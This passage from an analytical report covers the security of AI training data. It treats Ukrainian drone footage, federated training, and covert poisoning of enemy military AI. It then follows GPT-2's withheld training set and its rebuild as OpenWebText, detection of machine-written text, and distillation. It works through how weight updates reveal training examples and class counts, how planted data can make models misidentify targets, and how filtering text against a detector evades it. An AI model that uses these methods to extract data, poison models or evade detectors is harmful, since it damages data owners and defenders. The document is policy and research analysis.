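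Anthropic also does not say where the footage came from or how much there was. Heckman suggests soldiers' Telegram channels, accounts that publish compilations of drone strikes, archives kept by open-source investigators, and databases built by journalists and researchers, but stresses that nobody outside knows which it was. Nothing in the report points to Dataroom or Avengers Labs. The word "scraped" suggests public material. The team also sorted the targets themselves, which fits a public source because the files in Avengers Labs already have labels, but neither clue is conclusive.

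"Ukrainian combat footage" could mean video that Ukrainians filmed or video of fighting in Ukraine. The difference matters because Ukrainian drones mostly film Russian equipment. Russia could use their footage to train its drones to recognize people from above and Russian vehicles to spare, but the footage would contain few Ukrainian vehicles. Video from Russia's own drones would be more useful for learning to recognize those.

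Ukrainian strike videos might be more valuable to Russia for designing countermeasures. They are a rough public substitute for the data in Avengers Labs, since both show Russian vehicles through the cameras of Ukrainian drones. Russian engineers could use them to train a stand-in for Ukraine's models and test paint schemes on it. But people usually publish successful strikes, so the videos contain few of the vehicles a camouflage designer would most like to study, those the drones never found. The videos may also contain text from the drone's display or a military unit's logo. If most pictures of Russian trucks had the same logo in the corner, a model could learn to rely on the logo, like the image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag.

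### Footage as evidence

Many people publish war footage so that others can see what happened. The Center for Information Resilience has used material from soldiers, volunteers and civilians to verify and map more than 30,000 incidents in the war. Journalists and war crimes investigators can use this work. Heckman points out that the same clip may both document a strike and help train a weapon to recognise a person. The person who filmed it cannot control how others use it.

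Heckman does not conclude that people should stop filming, and with good reason, since the two uses overlap less than the example suggests. An investigator wants to know where and when a video was made and whether anyone has altered it. Street-level video of a damaged apartment building may be important in court but would not help a drone recognise a truck from the air. A developer wants thousands of clear pictures taken from a drone's height and may not care where they came from. The armed forces and their supporters publish a lot of this aerial video themselves.

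The amounts also differ greatly. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects drone video, holds well over 2 million hours, according to Heckman. Taking down the evidence of 30,000 incidents would probably do little to hinder a weapons developer who could find other footage, but it would remove much of what the public can check for itself. It also wouldn't affect copies that developers have already made.

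Drone video of an attack on a person is the hardest case because it is valuable for both purposes. An archive could publish the location, the date and a few still images, and give the original to courts and researchers on request, which would make bulk copying harder. But outsiders trust such archives partly because they can examine the videos themselves, and they would now have to trust the archive's staff. Restricting only bulk downloads would keep the videos public, though a patient scraper could still collect them one at a time.

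### Training without handing over the data

A controlled environment like Avengers Labs brings the developer's model to the data, which prevents a company from copying the dataset by accident or selling it, and lets the ministry remove the company's access later. But a trained model has to leave the environment to be useful. The three products already on the battlefield must carry weights in some form, and Russia can recover those from a crashed drone. So far, attacks on weights have recovered recognisable pictures only from small training sets, so few are likely to be recoverable from a model trained on millions of frames. A greater concern is that Russia could use the weights to estimate the mix of pictures in the training data. Test results could also reveal too much, for instance if a company could run unlimited tests on narrow groups of pictures.

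Controlled environments also require one country to hold all the data. *Federated training* avoids this by leaving each collection where it is. A coordinator sends a copy of the model to every participant, such as a Ukrainian unit and a British laboratory. Each participant briefly trains the copy on its own pictures and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an *update*. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more influence to participants with more pictures, and applies the result to the model. After many such rounds, the model has learned from all the collections. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports growing military interest in learning from the battlefield in near real time.

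An update can still reveal the pictures behind it. The simplest case is a model that multiplies an input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a number $b$. Suppose a participant trains it for one step on a single example. If $e$ is the model's error and $\eta$ is the size of the step, the changes are

$$\Delta w = -\eta e x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta e$$

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in $b$ gives $x$, the training example. If the weights change by (0.18, 0.04) and $b$ changes by 0.2, the example was (0.9, 0.2). With two examples and equal errors, the same division gives only their average. Image detectors are more complicated and train on many pictures at once, so an attacker usually has to search for pictures that would have produced the update. This resembles reconstruction from published weights but can be easier, because one update may depend on a few dozen pictures, while the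 finished weights depend on all of them.

Updates can also reveal how many examples of each class a participant has. Suppose a new model with four classes gives each a probability of 25%, and a participant trains it for one step on 100 pictures. In its last layer, the model adds a separate number to the score for each class. In standard training, each of these numbers changes in proportion to the number of pictures in that class minus 25. If an observer who knows the step size calculates differences of +35, −5, −10 and −20, the participant had 60 pictures of tanks, 20 of guns, 15 of missile launchers and 5 of trucks. Real updates combine several steps, which makes the count less exact, but an opponent may only need to know that trucks are rare.

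Cryptography can hide individual updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, but this makes it harder to notice a participant that sends harmful updates, such as a company whose computers Russian hackers control. Participants can also add noise, as in differential privacy, but this makes the model less accurate, especially on rare equipment.

*Synthetic data*, such as computer-generated pictures of vehicles, can reduce the need to share real footage. Britain and Ukraine list it among the research topics in their declaration. Developers can generate a truck in snow, or with a paint scheme that nobody has photographed yet, without revealing where a drone flew. However, a model can learn the simulator's artifacts, such as shadows that are too sharp, and fail on real video. An image generator trained on battlefield footage may also reproduce parts of that footage. If the synthetic data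 leaked, Russia could learn which vehicles and patterns the developers had included.

Britain and Ukraine could combine the methods by having a British company train a model on synthetic pictures in its own laboratory and then test it on real ones inside Avengers Labs. Fewer people would need access to the footage, and the ministry could limit the detail in the test results. The finished model would still be at risk in every drone that carried it.

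### Planting false data

If an enemy trains its models on footage it collects, someone could also plant misleading material where the enemy is likely to find it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of enemy military AI. The aim would be to make the enemy's models misidentify American equipment, or at least to make commanders trust them less.

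American law allows covert action of this kind only if the president formally approves it and notifies Congress. Conti thinks planners should also follow the principles of the law of war, even in peacetime, when these may not be binding. Under those principles, planners would corrupt only military systems, act only when they expect a real military advantage, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to that advantage.

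The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. A classifier draws a boundary between trucks and other objects, and false data that move the boundary can cause errors in both directions. If a weapon's model learns that army trucks look like civilian ones, the weapon may start to attack civilian ones. Conti accepts that an enemy might keep using a damaged system and that the United States could be blamed if the system killed civilians, but he still sees the enemy's poorer performance as a benefit. His view is less convincing for a weapon like the one the Russian team designed, which has "person" as a target class and no human to check its choices.

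The practical objections are also serious. Conti acknowledges that false data would make errors more likely but not certain, and that China and Russia are developing ways to screen their data. Wrong labels would have no effect on a team that labels the footage itself. In experiments by Suciu and colleagues, poisoning a malware detector rarely worked when the attacker knew only a fifth of its features. Someone who posts false videos online for an unknown team to collect would usually know even less about the system they were targeting, and might never find out whether the videos had worked.

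The enemy could retaliate in kind, and Conti considers the United States especially vulnerable because its armed forces and their suppliers rely on open, commercial and foreign data. False footage posted publicly would also reach unintended viewers, including allied developers and war crimes investigators. If Ukraine or an ally were caught planting fake combat videos, Russia could use this to dismiss real evidence of its attacks. Ukraine can avoid that risk by instead keeping clear pictures of its own vehicles off the internet, but this only works for vehicles that Russian drones have not already filmed.

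## GPT-2 and OpenWebText: rebuilding a withheld model

Ukraine protects its battlefield footage by not letting companies download it. In 2019 OpenAI also withheld the training set of its language model GPT-2, but it described how it had collected the text, and two students used that description to build a substitute. In this case OpenAI is the owner and the students are the opponents, although they wanted to publish a similar model, not to make GPT-2 fail.

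### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. By adding that word and predicting again, it can continue a user's opening sentence for several paragraphs. The largest version has 1.5 billion weights. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version and withheld the larger versions' weights, the training code and the training set, WebText.

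A footnote in the same announcement described much of how OpenAI built WebText. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", the points that other users award. The result was 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI also removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages and applied other, undisclosed cleaning rules.

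OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. In February it promised only to discuss the policy again in six months. In May it introduced "staged release", a plan to publish larger and larger versions of the model. MIT Technology Review describes this plan as a revised position.

| 2019 | Event |
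|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the version with 124 million weights |
| May | OpenAI releases 355 million, with samples of text from all four versions and part of WebText |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces a copy with 1.5 billion, but later decides not to release it |
| August | OpenAI releases 774 million |
| Between August and November | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen release their copy with 1.5 billion |
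| November | OpenAI releases its own 1.5 billion version |

### Rebuilding the training set

Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they made OpenWebText, their substitute for GPT-2's training data. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and extracted the links with more than three upvotes. They dropped links to Wikipedia and to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. Software then extracted the text from each remaining page and discarded pages that were not in English.

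OpenAI had not disclosed its cleaning rules, so OpenWebText's creators wrote their own. They removed near-duplicates, which they identified by the short sequences of text that documents shared, and documents shorter than 128 *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. This left 8,013,769 documents totaling 38 gigabytes, or 40 by the decimal definition, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019).

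These totals are almost exactly OpenAI's, but this is only weak evidence that the contents match, because different pages could add up to the same size. The students later compared OpenWebText with 260,000 WebText documents that OpenAI had published. Some of these were only 40 tokens long, so WebText included short texts that OpenWebText left out. None exceeded 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenWebText had no upper limit. OpenAI may have cut its samples at that length because GPT-2 cannot process more tokens at once. Searching OpenWebText for the 260,000 documents would have measured the overlap directly, but the students discuss only document length in their post.

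To train the model, they adapted the published code of Grover, a news-writing model with the same design as GPT-2, and kept most of its settings. Google supplied the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000. They reported that the copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test texts. This suggests that the copy predicted ordinary text about as well as GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the two models made the same mistakes.

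### When a recipe is enough

Leahy had used much the same method, with a much worse result. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google lent him hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. A second post, *Addendum* (2019), gives the perplexity of both models.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
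| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

A perplexity of 8.63 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among eight or nine words. On the same text, Leahy's model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 109 words.

Leahy attributed the gap mainly to his training settings. OpenAI's paper did not explain how the company had joined documents or changed the learning rate during training, so he had to guess. Gokaslan and Cohen had Grover's settings, which already worked on a similar collection of text. A description of the data was enough for them partly because others had published the training settings.

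A later attempt had a more detailed description to work from and more resources. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had described each of the seven sources in about a paragraph, but had not specified which five snapshots of the web it used or how it built the classifier that removed low-quality pages. Weber and colleagues chose their own snapshots, trained their own classifier, and set its threshold so that their web data was about as large as Meta's. They also had to withdraw one collection of books over copyright.

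Weber and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights scored 4.1 points below Meta's on a standard set of tests. It did about as well on tests that required a written answer, and fell behind only on those scored by the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers. They suspect that differences in the data contributed, but their older processors also forced them to train in smaller steps, so the 4.1 points can't be attributed only to what was missing from the recipe.

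These cases suggest that a good description of the training data is enough to build a dataset that can train a comparable model, if the builder also has the right settings, but the dataset won't necessarily contain the same documents. Many developers no longer publish even a description. Weber and colleagues note that most reports on leading language models give few details about the training data, if any.

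### For and against releasing the copy

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their model. The first was that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and many others could reproduce it if two beginners had. The second was that defenders needed access to a large language model, because such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text.

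According to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 so that it could first study the smaller ones in use and give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. Four research institutions were given early access under agreements to study risks such as extremist propaganda. A delay can be useful for these purposes even if others eventually copy the model.

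Leahy first planned to publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He thought even a poor copy might save someone else much of the computing needed to train a good one. People tend to overlook this risk of releasing weights if they judge a model only by the text it writes.

The premise that an adversary could do the same is partly true. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But these groups had chosen to talk to OpenAI, and Leahy and the Brown students had access to Google's hardware. A spammer might have had the skill but not the $50,000 to spend on computing.

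Using a published copy of a model requires much less than rebuilding it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who benefit most from a publication, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Published weights mostly help people who can't afford the training. The two students showed that people like them could build GPT-2, and by releasing the weights they also gave it to people who could not.

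This barrier has since almost disappeared for models as capable as GPT-2. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that outscored GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, compared with an estimated $43,000 for the original (Willison, 2026). The cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's nine-month delay would have halved the cost of a copy, so this kind of secrecy could only have been temporary.

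### Detecting a model's text with the model itself

The students took their second argument from the researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI who built Grover. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained the model on 120 gigabytes of news to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. They spent $10,000 collecting the data and about $25,000 training the largest version. Readers rated propaganda that Grover had rewritten as slightly more trustworthy than the human originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3).

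The researchers then turned Grover into a detector by training it to distinguish 5,000 articles it had generated from 5,000 written by people. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They concluded that developers should release strong generators, because defenders would otherwise have little recourse.

One explanation for the result is the way such models choose words. A common method, *nucleus sampling*, picks each word at random from the most likely candidates that together make up a share *p* of the probability, and never uses the rest. People do occasionally use unlikely words. If a person's words followed the model's probabilities, the chance of a text of *n* words containing none from the excluded part would be

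$$p^n$$

With *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 100, the chance that a human-written text contains no unlikely words is 1.7%, so a 100-word text without any is suspicious. The generator is the best tool for identifying which words the cut-off would have excluded. Without the cut-off, generated text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer, which detectors can also pick up.

The comparison between 92% and 73% is not quite fair because the best Grover detector was over four times as large as its largest rival. Grover's lead fell from 19 points to 9.4 when all the detectors had about 350 million weights. At that size, Grover identified the largest generator's articles with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT.

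Six months later, OpenAI's work on GPT-2 showed that a generator is not always the best detector of its own text. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a model that reads the words on both sides of a gap and was not designed to write text. It detected the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently did better than a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. OpenAI had far more examples of machine-written text than the 5,000 in the Grover experiment, which may explain part of the difference from Grover's result.

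A detector needs examples of the text it has to find. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2 in May, six months before it released the largest version's weights. Samples can give defenders much of the benefit of having the weights without giving anyone the generator, but they cannot cover everything an attacker might do with it. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell from around 84% to 76%. Defenders with the weights can fine-tune their own versions and train detectors on the output.

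### How close the copy has to be

A copied generator can supply training examples for a detector when the real one is unavailable. Zellers and colleagues tested this by giving a detector only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and filling the rest of its training set with articles from a smaller one. Its accuracy was about 78%, while a detector without the extra articles did little better than chance. In another test, a detector trained only on Grover's articles was 96% accurate at recognising news written by the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had not released.

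The training data may matter more than the exact model. Solaiman and colleagues cite work at Facebook in which detectors transferred well between generators of similar size trained on similar data, but much less well when the data differed. This is a good reason to rebuild WebText, because defenders could train a generator on OpenWebText to make realistic examples.

Defenders already had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 when Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy. OpenAI trained detectors on text from each size of GPT-2 and tested them on text from the largest. With nucleus sampling, the detector trained on the smallest model's text was 79.3% accurate, and the one trained on the 774-million-parameter model's text was 95.7% accurate. Training on the largest model's own text raised accuracy by only another 0.3 points, to 96.0%.

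The largest version did not help attackers much either. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI published in November, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the version before that. On these measures, most of the benefit and most of the risk had come with the release of the 774-million-parameter version in August, although the public argument was about the largest model.

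### What 95% accuracy is worth

By OpenAI's August estimate, detecting 95% of machine-written text falls short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy a working system would need. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector classifies about 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch about 95 of the 100, but it would also flag about 495 articles written by people, which is 84% of all the articles it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch all or nearly all of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten others.

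A weak detector can still be useful against someone who publishes a lot. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that Grover missed most text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. If it detects 2% of the articles these models generate, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one from an account that posts 200. A platform could then check the account for other signs, such as how fast it posts or whether it shares an IP address with hundreds of other accounts.

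The claim that defenders need examples from similar models has therefore held up well, but the broader claim that generators are the best basis for detection has not. Detecting text from many different models remains difficult. OpenAI released a detector for this purpose in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Defenders can now get examples by paying to use a model, without having its weights. They still need the weights to study what an attacker could do by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download.

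### Who gains from disclosure

The people who argued for publishing language models borrowed much of their reasoning from computer security, where researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw and publish it later. Gokaslan pointed out in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that these delays often last only about a month, much shorter than OpenAI's delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this comparison depends on how easy the problem is to repair. Disclosure favours defence when attackers would probably have found the knowledge anyway, an effective remedy exists, and defenders can distribute it cheaply. Software flaws often meet all three conditions, because the maker can write a patch in weeks and send it to every user. No patch can stop people from believing a well-written article. Physical flaws can also be hard to repair. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out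 a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Detectors were the remedy for fake text, but attackers could use them too. With a copy of the detector, they could generate many articles and publish only those that passed. When the Grover team filtered Grover's articles this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. OpenAI still released its detector with the final model, and acknowledged that this would help people evade it.

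A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and could have built its own GPT-2, so the Brown students' copy was probably more useful to defenders at small laboratories and universities. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as faster research.

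They also reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, each can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. They want researchers to ask instead what policy the whole field should follow. The students' title, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, resembles the reasoning they reject, though the students also made the separate argument about detection.

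By November 2019, OpenAI had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. This supports the students' view that release was fairly safe, but the evidence is limited because the company mostly watched public forums. Solaiman and colleagues mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and a state's propaganda agency would not have discussed its plans on a forum.

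### Distillation

Gokaslan and Cohen needed a description of OpenAI's data. In *distillation*, a developer instead has a stronger model write the training set. The developer sends it many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains their own model on the rest. This is a form of model extraction, as is copying a spam filter from its scores.

Suppose the stronger model gives each possible next word *v* the probability *p(v)*, and the copy gives it *q(v)*. If the developer can see these probabilities, they can train the copy to reduce

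$$-\sum_v p(v) \log q(v)$$

which is smallest when *q* and *p* are the same. A model's owner usually reveals only the words it chose. Training then reduces −log *q(v)* for each word in the answers, and the average of this over many answers is the same sum. Text alone therefore pushes the copy towards the same probabilities, but less efficiently. If "lorry" has a probability of 10%, it takes about 900 answers to estimate this to within about one percentage point. In practice, the copy also learns from similar sentences, so nobody has to ask the same question 900 times.

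On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

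The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account suits its own side, since the first supports tighter restrictions and the second gives more credit to Chinese engineers.

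Some arithmetic supports the second account. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. They would total a billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion in the rebuilt LLaMA data. A developer who buys them still needs a capable model to train on them, and the computing power and engineers to build that model. But a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model's reasoning or programming much more than its size suggests. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, but no such comparison of the accused companies' models is public.

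American companies have fewer ways to stop others from copying their models than OpenAI had in 2019. They can keep the weights and training data secret, but they sell the models' answers, which other developers can use to train their own models, a method called distillation. They can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, but a determined developer can spread the questions over many accounts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, so abilities they gain by distillation can reach people who could not have built such a model or paid for the answers.
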